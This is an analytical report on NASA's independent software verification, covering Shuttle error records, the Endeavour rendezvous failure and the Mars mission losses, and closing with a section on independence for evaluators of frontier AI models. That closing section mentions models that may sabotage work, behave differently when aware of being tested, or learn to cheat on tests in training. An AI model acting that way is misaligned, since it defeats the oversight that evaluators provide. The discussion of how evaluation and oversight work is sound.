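NASA presented the change as a way to strengthen its own technical skills, not to increase independence. Even so, it probably makes the checks slightly more independent, because a contractor may hope to win other work from the projects it checks. Civil servants have less to fear from an annoyed project manager, though cuts to the agency's budget could still affect them.

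Goddard's part in the hiring is more awkward. The center gives the program administrative support and has a say in which positions it can fill, but it also manages missions whose software Fairmont checks, including the James Webb Space Telescope. The National Research Council had wanted to avoid this kind of overlap for the Shuttle. Still, this tie is much weaker than the one between Intermetrics and the Shuttle board, because the safety office, not Goddard, is responsible for the program's technical work.

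## What have NASA's independent checkers caught?

The Shuttle program has the fullest published record of what independent checkers found. The National Research Council reported that by July 1992, Intermetrics and its subcontractor had written or prompted 37 discrepancy reports, which the program used to record software errors. Twelve described severity 1 errors, and three described severity 1N errors.

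NASA graded errors from 1 to 5 by the harm they could do, however unlikely that harm was. A severity 1 error could destroy the Shuttle or kill its crew. Severity 2 errors could keep the crew from completing the mission, severity 3 errors had a workaround, and grades 4 and 5 covered very minor faults in code or documents. A severity 1N error could also be fatal, but only if the crew broke established procedures, the Shuttle went beyond its physical limits, or more equipment failed than the design had to withstand. James Orr, who had helped test the primary software before the first flight, gives examples of severity 1 and 1N errors in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (2015). A missing delay in operating valves was severity 1 because it could have caused an explosion in the fuel lines. An error that needed four separate failures to take effect was severity 1N.

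The 37 reports probably understate what the checkers contributed. NASA staff and the developers told the committee that they had found or avoided other errors by talking with the checkers. A serious problem could also receive a low grade. When NASA upgraded the on-board computers, the software changed from 16-bit to 20-bit memory addresses, and programmers used some address bits that were reserved for the processor. Running the resulting instructions would have sent the computer to an unknown memory location. Intermetrics wrote five reports on this, but NASA graded them 4 and 5 because it could solve the problem by changing documents and the compiler, neither of which was on board during flight.

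### Errors between the primary and backup software

Four of the severity 1 reports concerned how the primary and backup software worked together. One described a scenario that could have shut down all of the Shuttle's main engines. The other three described errors that could have caused the loss of the orbiter and its crew if the crew had needed the backup software while aborting an ascent.

An older error made two sound programs dangerous in combination. Before launch, IBM's primary software passed several guidance values, adjusted for the day's winds, to Rockwell's backup software. In 1983, IBM's program sent four of these values in a different order from the one Rockwell's program used. The primary software would have flown the Shuttle correctly, but if the crew had switched to the backup, its guidance would have failed during the ascent. IBM had released its software without checking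 how the backup received the values. Staff preparing a crew simulator found the mistake as soon as they ran the two programs together.

The National Research Council wrote that the Shuttle flew with this error, while Orr wrote that it never did. Orr gives more detail, including when the simulator staff found the error and which mission's software contained it, so Orr's account is probably right.

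Such errors survived because the contractors' inspections went no further than the written description of the interface. The contractors also followed different coding rules, and some treated their checking procedures as proprietary, so one company could not easily learn from another's mistakes. NASA relied on many organizations to spot a bad requirement before programming began, and on tests to catch whatever they missed. The committee found no coordinated analysis of the whole system. Intermetrics' job included examining how the two programs interacted.

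### Why rare conditions received little testing

Inspectors at the development contractors asked about abnormal conditions only when checking how a repeated calculation ends and how the software handles a task it cannot finish in one pass. Herbert Hecht, who studied errors in two releases for NASA, found that rare conditions were the leading cause of the problems testers found late. He estimated that handling rare conditions better during design and early testing could have prevented over half of all failures and over two-thirds of the most severe ones.

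IBM had discovered a problem with multi-pass tasks in September 1981, when the four primary computers froze while a crew was practicing an emergency landing in Spain with all three engines out. The third engine had failed about a second after the second, and that failure restarted a routine before its first run had finished. The crew successfully switched to the backup, and IBM searched its code for similar weaknesses.

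It missed one error, which had been in the software since before the first flight and stayed there until March 1986. The error could cut off fuel to the control jets if a second engine failed during a particular 1.5-second period of an abort. According to Orr, somebody had apparently examined the variable but explained the problem away, because the requirements for aborts were confusing. The simulators rarely ran aborts of this kind, so they were unlikely to expose the mistake.

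Testers were also short of computer time. Before the first flight, Orr had three hours each weekend for a test that needed 18 hours, so one run took six or seven weeks. Capacity remained tight until NASA finished upgrading the computers in 1991. Testers with so little time will naturally run the expected cases first.

Intermetrics, which focused on ascent and descent, found seven severity 1 errors in how the software defined and verified abort scenarios, but NASA waived six of them.

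### What did the outside checkers add to IBM's own checks?

IBM reported that its internal checks found about 80 percent of errors before it built each new version of the software and 98 percent before it first released that version. These percentages give a misspelled comment the same weight as a fatal error, and they can only include errors that somebody eventually found. Orr counted more than 300 errors still in the primary software when Challenger was lost, and people kept finding them for the next 25 years.

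Even so, IBM was a strong checker. When it found an error, it looked for similar ones elsewhere and changed the review in which the error had been missed. It also had 153 people working on the Shuttle's software, who averaged 13 years' experience with it, while Intermetrics had 24 people who averaged 6.7 years with Shuttle systems.

Orr counted 17 severity 1 errors in released versions of the primary software since 1981. The software's own team found ten, crew simulations exposed four, NASA's avionics laboratory found two, and McDonnell Douglas, a NASA subcontractor, found one. Intermetrics found none. These counts seem at first to show that the outside checkers added nothing.

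The dates make this a poor test of Intermetrics, however, because IBM's code probably had few potentially fatal errors left when the company began its independent checks. Of the 15 such errors that Orr described individually, the last was discovered on April 29, 1988, just before those checks began. While the Shuttle was grounded after the Challenger accident, NASA and its contractors re-examined the software and found five potentially fatal errors that had already flown. According to Orr, nobody found another in primary software that had flown after flights resumed in September 1988.

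The McDonnell Douglas discovery is better evidence for outside checking in general. An analyst there read the code and noticed that one value started at zero instead of three, the number of main engines, so the software would have mishandled an engine failure in the first 40 milliseconds after the boosters ignited. IBM had missed the error, which had been there since the first flight.

In a later study, *The Role of Independent Verification and Validation*, Zelkowitz and Rus counted about 780 issues in Intermetrics' tracking system that the checkers had opened between 1988 and mid-1999. Of these, 18 were severity 1 and four were severity 2. An issue was a question to settle, not necessarily an error, and about a third of the issues concerned documentation.

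The published totals look similar, but they count different things:

| Source | What it counts | Software covered | Severity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Research Council, on the outside checkers | Error reports they wrote or prompted, 1988–1992 | Primary, backup and main engine controller | 12 |
| National Research Council, on IBM | Error reports on released versions since 1981 | Primary | 16 |
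| Orr | Code errors in released versions since 1981 | Primary | 17 |
| Zelkowitz and Rus | Issues the outside checkers tracked, 1988–1999 | Primary and backup | 18 |

Subtracting one row from another doesn't give the outside checkers' contribution. Orr's total leaves out the backup software and any error caught before release, and the primary software's quality statistics counted severity 1N errors under severity 3. Most of Intermetrics' 12 serious reports therefore probably concerned the backup software, its connection with the primary, or versions that IBM had not yet released. IBM might have caught some of the errors in unreleased versions itself. The errors involving both programs are stronger evidence for the value of outside checking, because neither developer was looking for them.

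A severity 1 report also does not mean that an accident was avoided. Orr estimated a one in six chance that the conditions for one error would arise, and about a one in 100,000 chance for the error McDonnell Douglas found.

Zelkowitz and Rus reported that far fewer defects slipped through than before 1988. Since then, only one severity 1 issue had flown, and it was in code that was not in use. But NASA had made other improvements in the same period, including the post-Challenger review and new computers that let testers run at least twice as many tests at once, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of Intermetrics from the effects of those improvements. *Defect evolution in a product line environment* (Zelkowitz and Rus, 2004), a longer version of the study, concluded that its findings "reaffirm the value of IV&V". Zelkowitz and Rus received their funding through NASA's IV&V facility.

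### Was it worth $3.2 million a year?

By 1992, NASA had cut the outside checkers from 40 people to 24 and the functions they covered from 15 to six. They still checked guidance and control, engine control, sequencing and data processing, but no longer checked others, including the software that handled redundant equipment.

The Shuttle managers who wanted to end the outside checking acknowledged that it had been valuable and effective, and said they would have kept a robust version if cost were not a concern. But they believed that the software and its developers' checks were mature enough to do without it. They wanted evidence that it reduced risk enough to justify its cost. They also complained that earlier reviews had lacked a full description of the developers' checks. NASA now had one, written by Intermetrics.

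The National Research Council committee compared the $3.2 million with the cost of an accident. Endeavour, the orbiter that replaced Challenger, had cost about $2 billion. The committee disagreed that finding fewer errors meant the software was safe, since a single error could be enough to cause an accident. It also disagreed that old software was stable. The two latest updates had changed 28,000 and 32,000 lines of code, more than any earlier update, and the second had introduced the error that disrupted Endeavour's satellite rendezvous.

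The committee also considered NASA's alternatives. The safety office at the Johnson Space Center had offered to take over part of the work, but its staff would have checked whether the contractors followed their procedures, not whether the software was correct. No office in NASA had the people or tools to replace Intermetrics quickly. The committee thought a proposal to spend the money on a new compiler was less important.

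Its cost argument is reasonable but incomplete. If only the price of an orbiter counted, spending $3.2 million a year would be worthwhile if it cut the yearly chance of losing one by about one in 625. NASA later estimated, in figures Orr reproduced, that by the Shuttle's final year a software error would cause a catastrophe in about one ascent in 4,400. At seven flights a year, roughly the rate of the early 1990s, that is about one chance in 630 each year. To pay for themselves on this basis, the outside checkers would have had to remove about as much risk as NASA thought remained in the Shuttle's final year.

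They may well have done so, and the case is much easier to make if we count the crew's lives and the cost of grounding the fleet. But by then NASA put the total risk of losing a Shuttle and its crew at one in 90, so software accounted for only about 2 percent of it. The managers therefore had some reason to believe that the money might buy more safety elsewhere. The committee said that nobody could accurately compare software risks with other risks, which weakened both its own case and the managers'.

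NASA had also asked the committee not to evaluate how well Intermetrics and its subcontractor performed. The committee found this restriction difficult because the case for keeping the work depended partly on what the two companies could do.

IBM, Rockwell and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the engine software, objected to the committee's statement that the development process was inadequate without IV&V. Each said the evidence did not support this for its own part of the work. The committee replied that it had meant the process as a whole, and criticized their "parochial attitude". Both sides could be right, because each organization might check its own component well while nobody checked the connections between components. But Marshall had some reason to complain, because the committee later acknowledged that it had been unable to evaluate Rocketdyne's engine software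 fully.

### Projects with and without independent checkers

The Shuttle figures don't show what would have happened without the outside checkers. Estimating that requires comparing similar projects that differ mainly in whether they had IV&V. The Software Engineering Laboratory at the Goddard Space Flight Center tried such a comparison around 1980. It added checkers to two projects writing ground software for satellites and compared them with two similar projects from the previous two years.

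The checkers examined requirements and designs, ran their own tests, and reported everything they found, without making repairs themselves. They and the developers worked in different parts of the same contractor, Computer Sciences Corporation. This arrangement was closer to internal IV&V than to classical IV&V, as the National Research Council later defined them.

Page, in *Methodology Evaluation*, reported one large benefit. Requirements errors made up a much smaller share of the errors recorded after programming began, down by 84 to 90 percent. The laboratory did not formally record errors during design, so it inferred that the checkers had cleared up these problems before programming started. Most of the other results were disappointing:

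| Measure | Two earlier projects | Two projects with checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of design errors affecting several components | 23% and 18% | 26% and 23% |
| Share of errors found after acceptance testing began | 18.2% and 23.0% | 15.6% and 17.5% |
| Effort to correct one of those late errors, relative to the average error | 2.78 and 2.76 | 2.88 and 2.76 |

The software with checkers had more errors per line in operation than the laboratory's average. The two projects also cost about 85 percent more than the earlier pair. That figure probably exaggerates the cost of IV&V, because the earlier projects seem to have been unusually cheap. The two projects cost about 50 percent more than the laboratory's average project. The checkers' own work accounted for less than half of that increase. Most of the rest came from the developers, whose productivity fell partly because of the time they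 spent dealing with the checkers.

Page called the experiment "a management headache" but attributed some of the result to inexperience, and expected IV&V to be worthwhile on larger projects and on flight software. A later paper from the laboratory, *A practical experience with independent verification and validation*, repeated that IV&V had improved neither the process nor the product in these cases. Even so, Coon's *Improving the Software Testing Process* reports that in 1992 the laboratory gave all functional testing to an independent team, replacing two rounds of tests with one.

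A Virginia Tech study funded by NASA's Langley Research Center reached the opposite conclusion. Two groups developed software from the same requirements, and only one had independent checkers, who used a method based on the Army's. *Adding Value to the Software Development Process* (1998) reports that the group with checkers found errors earlier, removed them faster and produced a more robust system. The study also appeared in a professional magazine as *Evaluating the effectiveness of independent verification and validation* (Arthur, Gröner and colleagues, 1999). *Verification and Validation Without Independence* (Arthur and Nance, 2000) summarizes the study and reports that the checked group detected errors a full phase earlier and removed them with half the effort.

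This comparison was fairer than Goddard's because both groups had the same requirements. But with only one group on each side, the better result might have come from better programmers. The differences were statistically significant, but a test on the errors of two groups cannot rule that out. *A Study and Project-Based Evaluation of the Software Engineering Evaluation System (SEES)* (1997) calls the work a "quasi-experiment".

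Estimates of financial return vary with when the checkers start. Arthur and Nance cited a 1981 study by Radatz, which estimated that IV&V would save 92 to 180 percent of its cost if it began with the requirements, roughly breaking even or better, but only 20 to 28 percent if it began with coding. They also cited Lewis's estimate that IV&V adds 10 to 18 percent to development costs, with the lower figures for larger projects. Goddard's checkers had also reviewed requirements and designs, but they produced no such savings.

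Many of the people who measured the benefits of IV&V had some connection with the work. Arthur helped to run the Virginia Tech experiment and then cited it in a paper subtitled "A Recipe for Failure", which argued for IV&V. *A Case Study of IV&V Cost Effectiveness* (Neal, McCaugherty and colleagues, 1997) examined the checking of values that NASA updated on the day of a Shuttle launch. McCaugherty worked for Intermetrics, and NASA funded the research. These connections do not make the results wrong, but Goddard's unfavorable result deserves some extra weight because the laboratory had hoped for a better one.

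These experiments would not settle the Shuttle dispute even if they had been run perfectly. They measured ordinary errors, effort and cost on fairly small projects. The main reason for checking the Shuttle independently was to prevent rare errors that could kill a crew, and a comparison of two or four projects is far too small to show whether IV&V does that.

### NASA's recent claims

NASA's later public figures are harder to interpret than those for the Shuttle. NASA's *Economic Output, Education, and More* reports that in fiscal 2022 the agency's IV&V program identified, mitigated and closed 26 high-priority risks affecting 15 projects. Of those risks, 21 related directly to software assurance.

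A risk is something that might go wrong, so the 26 risks should not be counted as errors. NASA described them as both "internal and external", which suggests that some may have concerned the program's own operations. In the announcement, NASA gave no severity grades and did not say whether the projects would have found the same problems themselves. The Shuttle reports at least distinguished a potentially fatal error from a documentation fault. Similar grades, and the stage at which the checkers found each problem, would make it much easier to judge what the program now contributes.

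## What did the checks miss, and why?

Even complete figures on the errors that NASA's checkers caught would leave out the ones that got past them. An error can get past independent checkers in four ways:

- They never examine the software that contains it.
- They examine some of the software, but somebody restricts the scope of their work.
- They find the error, and managers decide to fly with it.
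- They examine the faulty software and overlook the error.

Of the four explanations, only oversight is clearly the checkers' own fault. The other three depend on whoever controls the money, the scope of the work or the decision to launch. Restricted scope is the best documented, because the National Research Council's committee reconstructed how NASA cut short an analysis that might have exposed the fault in Endeavour's rendezvous software. Oversights are much harder to establish because doing so requires a record of exactly what the checkers looked at.

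### How the Endeavour rendezvous failed

The Intelsat satellite had been stuck in too low an orbit since March 1990, when it failed to separate from its rocket's second stage. Endeavour's crew reached it on the fourth and fifth days of their mission in May 1992 but could not capture it. *Lessons Learned From Seven Space Shuttle Missions* (Goodman, 2007) describes the third approach, on the seventh day. Lambert targeting, the software routine that calculated the engine firing needed to put Endeavour on course for the satellite, had already worked 35 times on this mission. This time it never settled on an answer, and it failed again after the crew reloaded the software.

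Three astronauts were already in the airlock, ready to catch the satellite by hand, and Endeavour did not have enough propellant to delay this approach and still make a fourth. Mission Control decided to wait one more orbit. It calculated the remaining firings on the ground and read them to the crew, who caught the satellite. The committee had instead described the workaround as sending up a suitable value for position and velocity. Goodman's version is probably more reliable, because Goodman recreated the failed calculation during the investigation.

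Investigators traced the failure to a small shared function that returns the middle of three numbers. Programmers can use such a function to keep a value within two limits, because it returns the value if it lies between them and the nearer limit if it doesn't. The Lambert routine gave the function one number in double precision and two in single precision, which stores only about half as many digits.

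Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the right answer is 7.1234567 and the upper limit, stored with fewer digits, is 7.12345. The function will return 7.12345 every time, and a routine that requires a closer match will never finish.

A repair made the mismatch dangerous. In 1989, somebody discovered that the function treated all three numbers as single precision, although it was meant for double precision, and programmers corrected it. Until then, the function had presumably cut every number to the same length, so extra digits in one of them made no difference. Endeavour's flight was the first to attempt a rendezvous with the corrected function.

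IBM had followed its instructions. The requirements stated the precision of each Lambert variable, so an IBM manager could truthfully tell the press that the company had coded the software properly and that the software had passed its tests. IBM's inspection rules did not prohibit mixing single and double precision, but Rockwell's rules for the backup software required a written justification before a programmer put a double-precision result into a single-precision variable.

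The routine would have worked if all of its variables had been double precision. Single precision was the default because memory had always been scarce on the Shuttle's computers. Their memory had more than doubled since the first flight, but the National Research Council found no sign that anyone had considered using some of the added memory to remove these mismatches in precision.

### Why the analysis stopped short

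NASA already knew that mixed precision could cause trouble. After an earlier error report about it, the Shuttle Avionics Software Control Board asked the developers and Intermetrics to look for other cases. Intermetrics built a tool that found more than 3,400 mixed-precision assignments (instructions that copy a value into a variable) in the primary software. The company sorted them by whether the copy lost the most significant part of the number, only the least significant part, or nothing.

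Intermetrics analyzed every assignment that lost part of a number, but it did not investigate the Lambert code in detail. Before flight STS-39, the program had limited the analysis to safety-critical functions to save money, and it did not classify rendezvous targeting as safety-critical. Intermetrics did not run a similar analysis on the backup software, for lack of time and resources.

The classification itself was reasonable. Goodman writes that the failure never threatened the safety of the flight, though it could have made the rescue fail. There was too little money to examine everything, so it made sense to start with the functions that could kill a crew. But nobody then examined the rest. The committee concluded that the checkers should cover noncritical functions too, because these can sometimes cause critical situations.

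The restriction was also hard to see from outside. When NASA cut the number of checkers, on-orbit guidance, navigation and control stayed on the list of functions they covered, according to the National Research Council. Anyone reading that list could have assumed the rendezvous software was getting a thorough independent check.

Intermetrics said it had done the precision work as systems engineering, separately from its IV&V role, because the work meant tracing values through many functions and judging what ranges they might take in flight. This complicates the committee's use of the case, because the task the program cut was, strictly speaking, not part of IV&V. The case is still relevant because the Shuttle program controlled the money for both kinds of work. If tracing a value from one function to another really fell outside normal IV&V, the independent checks had a larger gap than a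 single canceled analysis.

### Would a full analysis have found the error?

The committee wrote that if Intermetrics had been able to continue, it "may well have discovered" the error, or would at least have recommended resolving every precision mismatch. The committee was right to hedge, partly because of the dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1989 | Somebody discovers the fault in the shared function |
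| Before STS-39, planned for April 23, 1991 | The program limits the precision analysis |
| 1991 | NASA incorporates software release OI-21, which introduces the rendezvous error |
| May 1992 | The routine fails on Endeavour |

The launch date comes from the *STS-39 Space Shuttle Mission Report*. If IBM wrote the faulty version after the analysis had ended, finishing the analysis might not have helped. According to an account of the Shuttle's software process on AgileConnection, a release typically took ten months to develop and eight more to verify. On that schedule, programmers would have finished any version released in 1991 by about the end of April 1991. The faulty code therefore probably existed, at least in draft, when the program limited the analysis or soon afterward. But the year given for OI-21 may refer to a milestone other than its release, and Intermetrics may have been studying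 an older release.

In an older release, the mismatch was probably present but harmless, because the uncorrected function ignored the extra digits. An analyst would have had to realize that a correction elsewhere in the software would soon make the mismatch harmful. That was possible, since people in the program had known about the function's fault since 1989, but it would have been difficult.

The way Intermetrics sorted the assignments might also have hidden the problem. The committee described the faulty practice as putting single-precision values into double-precision variables and comparing the two kinds. Copying a value that way loses no precision, so the tool might have classed the mismatch that caused the failure as harmless. Still, the committee also mentioned loss-of-precision problems in the Lambert code, so a detailed study would at least have led someone to the right routine.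 The committee's more modest claim, that Intermetrics would have recommended fixing every mismatch, is easier to accept because it doesn't assume anyone would have foreseen this failure.

An analysis done before programmers corrected the shared function came closer to finding the error. According to Goodman, it covered every place in the flight software that used the function, which should have included the Lambert routine. Goodman does not identify who did the analysis, so the miss can't be attributed to Intermetrics, but it shows that people could look directly at this code and not see the problem. The software tests, the tests on real flight computers and the crew's simulations also missed it. Only one maneuver in the rendezvous was vulnerable to the error.

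Goodman reports that while Endeavour was still in orbit, engineers searched the rest of its guidance software and found no other mixed precision. Since Intermetrics had counted thousands of mixed-precision assignments, he presumably means they found none likely to cause similar trouble. NASA loosened the routine's limits for the next rendezvous flight, in April 1993, and flew a permanent correction that June. It also added a feature to help the routine reach an answer. That feature caused another targeting failure, which was discovered five days before a launch in September.

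### Software that never reached the checkers

The program could also miss whole projects, sometimes because its staff did not know they existed. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Independent Verification and Validation of Software* (2003), NASA's policy required the Fairmont facility to work with project managers on how much IV&V their software needed, but nobody gave the facility a complete list of projects. Its staff tried to compile one by contacting people at NASA's centers and searching the agency's websites. The auditors praised the effort but found the list incomplete and inaccurate.

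One project the checks missed was the Fluids and Combustion Facility, a $72 million laboratory for the International Space Station that was expected to host more than 100 experiments. After the auditors raised the matter, Fairmont told the project's manager to assess whether the software needed IV&V, and the project decided it did. The omission is evidence of a gap in coverage, but the auditors reported no failure in the laboratory's software. NASA's current fixed categories should make such omissions easier to spot.

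A larger gap came from NASA's contract with the California Institute of Technology, which runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) for the agency. JPL manages many of NASA's planetary missions, but NASA's IV&V policy applied to it only as far as the contract required it, and the contract in force in early 2003 did not mention IV&V. JPL's internal rules did not require its project managers to assess the need for IV&V either. NASA officials told the auditors that amending a contract that was about to expire would not be prudent or cost-effective, and they put the requirement into the next one, which took effect that October.

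NASA chose the software for the communications satellite TDRS-K as a candidate for IV&V in 2009 but had no money for the work. Although the project's managers were not required to do anything more, they arranged extra verification and validation to gain confidence in the software. After launch, the software let noise from a gyro, a sensor that helps a satellite work out which way it is facing, interfere with operations. As a result, the satellite had trouble reaching its proper orbit, and controllers had to send up a software change to fix the problem.

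In the main text of its 2014 audit, the NASA Office of Inspector General describes the project's extra checks as technically independent of the developer, but not managerially or financially. In a footnote, it says they were not "managerially, technically, and financially independent", which could mean either that they lacked all three kinds of independence or that they lacked at least one. The second reading is consistent with the main text, which is more specific. If the main text is correct, people outside the development organization checked the software and either missed the fault or never examined the part that contained it.

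The auditors wrote that there was "no certainty" that Fairmont would have done better. They confirmed, however, that the IV&V program had listed reaching orbit as a high-risk function of the software and could have examined the code that controlled the gyro. So the checkers would probably have looked in the right area, but they might still have missed the fault. NASA had also failed to record the problem in the project's risk database. TDRS-L, another satellite in the same series, did not receive IV&V in 2014, again for lack of money.

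### The two Mars spacecraft lost in 1999

NASA lost Mars Climate Orbiter on September 23, 1999, as it arrived at Mars. The spacecraft controlled its orientation with spinning wheels and occasionally fired small thrusters to slow them. Each firing nudged it slightly off course. Software at Lockheed Martin, the main contractor, calculated the size of each nudge so that JPL's navigators could allow for it. The program reported these figures in pound-seconds, but the navigators' software treated them as newton-seconds and therefore underestimated each nudge by a factor of 4.45. The orbiter was supposed to pass 226 kilometers above Mars. Later estimates put its altitude at 57 kilometers, below the 80-kilometer minimum considered survivable.

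A written specification had required metric units, and the equivalent software on board the spacecraft used them correctly. Endeavour's Lambert routine had failed despite meeting its requirements, but the orbiter's ground software violated a requirement that an ordinary verification test could have checked.

The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board listed "inadequate" IV&V of the ground software among the project's weaknesses. It added that nobody appeared to have done the end-to-end testing that would have compared the software's output with the specification. "Inadequate" could mean that an outside team checked only part of the software or that no outside team checked it at all, so the loss could be an example of either failure.

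The board also found that the project had not identified which parts of the ground software were critical to the mission. It thought a rigorous definition of critical software might have led to the faulty program getting the review it needed. The Endeavour failure had a related cause, since the Shuttle program limited the precision analysis to functions it had classed as safety-critical. NASA's checkers still rely on such rankings, so a mistake in one can leave a dangerous fault unexamined even if the checkers do everything else well.

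The project had a later chance to save the orbiter that didn't depend on independent checks. The navigators began using the thruster files in April 1999 and noticed within a week that something was wrong with the files. They discussed the problem by email instead of filing a formal report, and nobody resolved it before the spacecraft reached Mars five months later.

Mars Polar Lander disappeared on December 3, 1999. It was not designed to send data during its descent, so nobody can be sure what happened. The Mars Program Independent Assessment Team (2000), which NASA's Administrator set up, concluded that the landing legs probably produced a false touchdown signal as they unfolded, which caused the software to shut down the engines too early. The software was not required to clear false signals before it relied on the leg sensors. When the whole lander was tested, the sensors were wired wrongly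 because of a design error, so the false signals did not show up. Nobody repeated the test with the correct wiring.

Verification alone would not have exposed this fault, because the requirement was missing. The team blamed the project's inadequate software design and testing. That finding does not show whether an independent checker ever studied the touchdown software, so the lander cannot count as a failure of IV&V or as proof of what happens without it.

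A shortage of money is a better-supported explanation for both losses than the gap in JPL's contract. The two spacecraft together cost about $190 million to develop, slightly less than Mars Pathfinder alone, and the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team judged the project underfunded by at least 30 percent. Largely to save money, the project also made much less use of JPL's own specialists, who might have noticed the risks. JPL managed both missions, but the auditors described the policy and contract as they stood in 2003, more than three years after the losses.

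### Errors that NASA knew about and accepted

Intermetrics filed a formal error report on one of the seven severity 1 errors it found in abort scenarios, and NASA granted waivers for the other six. A waiver meant that the Shuttle program recognized the error and accepted the risk. Programmers might correct it later if they had time, but it would not delay a flight.

Waivers were routine. On one flight in late 1992, the primary software had 50 waivers, all carried over from an earlier flight. The National Research Council noted that three of the 50 covered severity 1N errors but did not mention any for severity 1 errors. NASA may have corrected or downgraded the six abort errors by then, or those errors may have been in the backup software.

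Accepting a potentially fatal error can be sensible. Severity grades did not account for likelihood, and an error in an abort scenario could matter only if something else had already gone badly wrong. Correcting the code also has risks, as NASA learned when the repair of one shared function disabled Endeavour's rendezvous routine. Rushing to fix every remote fault just before launch might make a program's software more dangerous.

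Even so, it is difficult to tell whether these six waivers were justified, because the committee gave neither the odds of each scenario nor the program's reasons for accepting it. The Shuttle program also made the decisions itself while having to keep flights on schedule, and the committee feared that the lack of any appeal would gradually make the checkers less effective. Unlike a silent decision to do nothing, though, a waiver leaves a record. Later engineers could look up an error that the Shuttle program had waived, whereas TDRS-K's risk database did not show that its software had gone without IV&V.

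### Errors that checkers examined and overlooked

The clearest examples of overlooked errors come from the developers' own checks. IBM's reviewers missed three of the severity 1 errors in released versions of the company's software. IBM traced such errors back to the review that should have caught them, so the reviewers clearly had a chance to find these three.

None of the failures described above shows NASA's outside checkers studying faulty code and approving it. That is weaker evidence of their skill than it might seem. The investigators of the Mars Climate Orbiter loss, for instance, looked for its causes and did not try to assess each person who had reviewed the software. To show that the checkers had missed a fault, the investigators would need to know which code the checkers had examined, how closely, and what they had concluded.

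From 1981 until the committee's report in 1993, 12 errors below severity 1 affected the Shuttle's primary software during flight. Three threatened the mission, and crews or controllers worked around the other nine. All 12 had passed every check that NASA and its contractors applied. But Intermetrics only began its independent checks in 1988, and the committee's total does not separate earlier errors from later ones, so we can't tell from it how many errors the independent checks missed.

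Goodman describes further problems with the Shuttle's software before flights in 1993 and 1994 and during one in 1998, when the outside checkers were certainly at work. Goodman considers none of them a threat to safety, and each counts as an oversight only if the checkers examined the part of the software that failed. Zelkowitz and Rus counted one severity 1 issue in software flown since 1988. That count comes closer to measuring serious oversights, but it could include only errors found by 1999.

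## What would technical independence mean for an AI evaluator?

An AI evaluator cannot tell how a model will behave by reading its code, the way NASA's checkers could with flight software, and the developer decides how much else the evaluator sees. The National Research Council's three conditions for technical independence still make sense for AI evaluators. The evaluator needs people who did not build the model, an understanding of the model that does not come from the developer, and tools that are its own or separately tested. All three are harder to meet when the evaluator is trying to find out what goals a model has.

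### People and judgment

The easiest condition to confirm is that the evaluator's staff are separate from the developer's. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, does not build the models it assesses. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess, or depend on it financially or operationally.

Personal ties are harder to rule out. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside. The National Research Council's rule was looser and excluded only people who had worked on the system. But friends and office neighbors tend to pick up the same ideas about which dangers are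 likely, so these ties matter more for whether evaluators form their own understanding of the risks than for who may serve as an evaluator.

The pool of qualified auditors is also small. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, notes that many experts own shares in those companies and that excluding them all could leave too few auditors. It would bar the lead auditor from directly holding shares in the company, make everyone else disclose theirs, and require a waiting period before anyone moves between a developer and an auditor.

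The best public evidence that METR forms its own view is its disagreements with Anthropic. In March, METR (2026) reviewed the company's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. METR thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened Anthropic's alignment assessment, and it pointed to minor misbehavior that the assessment had missed. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report on the risks of automating AI research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. In its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

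METR would be unlikely to have raised these objections if it had simply absorbed Anthropic's reasoning. Still, each of its reviews started from a case Anthropic had written, and the National Research Council had warned that people tend to reason from the first solution someone proposes. METR agreed in both March and November that the risk of catastrophe was low, though only the March review was mainly about a model's goals. The reviews alone don't show whether METR agreed because of the evidence or because it started from Anthropic's case.

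In October 2026, Anthropic began giving METR staff what it calls employee-like access. Six of them received company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). This arrangement resembles IEEE's integrated form of IV&V, in which checkers work alongside the developers, and it reduces technical independence in the same way.

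### What could an evaluator read?

NASA's checkers followed a hazard from the mission's concept to the finished code. An AI evaluator could follow a tendency in a similar way, although the materials are less exact:

| NASA's checkers read | Closest equivalent for an AI model | What it could reveal about goals |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Behavior specification | How the developer wants the model to act |
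| Design documents | Training data and environments | Which behavior the training rewarded, including by accident |
| Earlier software releases | Intermediate versions of the model | When a tendency appeared, or stopped showing |
| Source code | Weights and internal activations | What the model registers but does not write down |
| Test results | The developer's tests and incident records | How the model behaved, sometimes in real use |
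| Nothing similar | Reasoning text | The steps the model writes out before it acts |

Training environments, the practice tasks in which a model acts and receives a score, may be the most useful item in the table. If an environment rewarded a model for passing a program's tests by any means, an evaluator who read the scoring rule would know to look for a habit of cheating. With access to only the finished model, the evaluator would have to discover any such habit by testing.

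Weights are the numbers that training leaves behind, and activations are the numbers a model computes from them as it handles a particular input. Access to these numbers doesn't guarantee that evaluators can interpret them, but they can extract some information. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, trained simple statistical classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's activations whether a claim was true. Pairs of models jointly accepted 13.3 percent of false claims when the researchers used their written answers, but only 9.1 percent when they used the probes. The activations therefore held some information that the answers did not. But determining whether a claim such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" is true is much simpler than determining what a model is trying to achieve.

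Reasoning text, which has no equivalent in flight software, is easier to read. But it is less dependable than code, because a model can act on something it has not written down.

### What did evaluators receive in 2025 and 2026?

For its June assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) could run the final model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards, over the internet, but it did not hold the weights. OpenAI also gave METR the raw reasoning text, a guide to setting up the model's tools, written answers to questions about risk, and information about incidents inside the company. METR did not list training data or training environments among the things it received.

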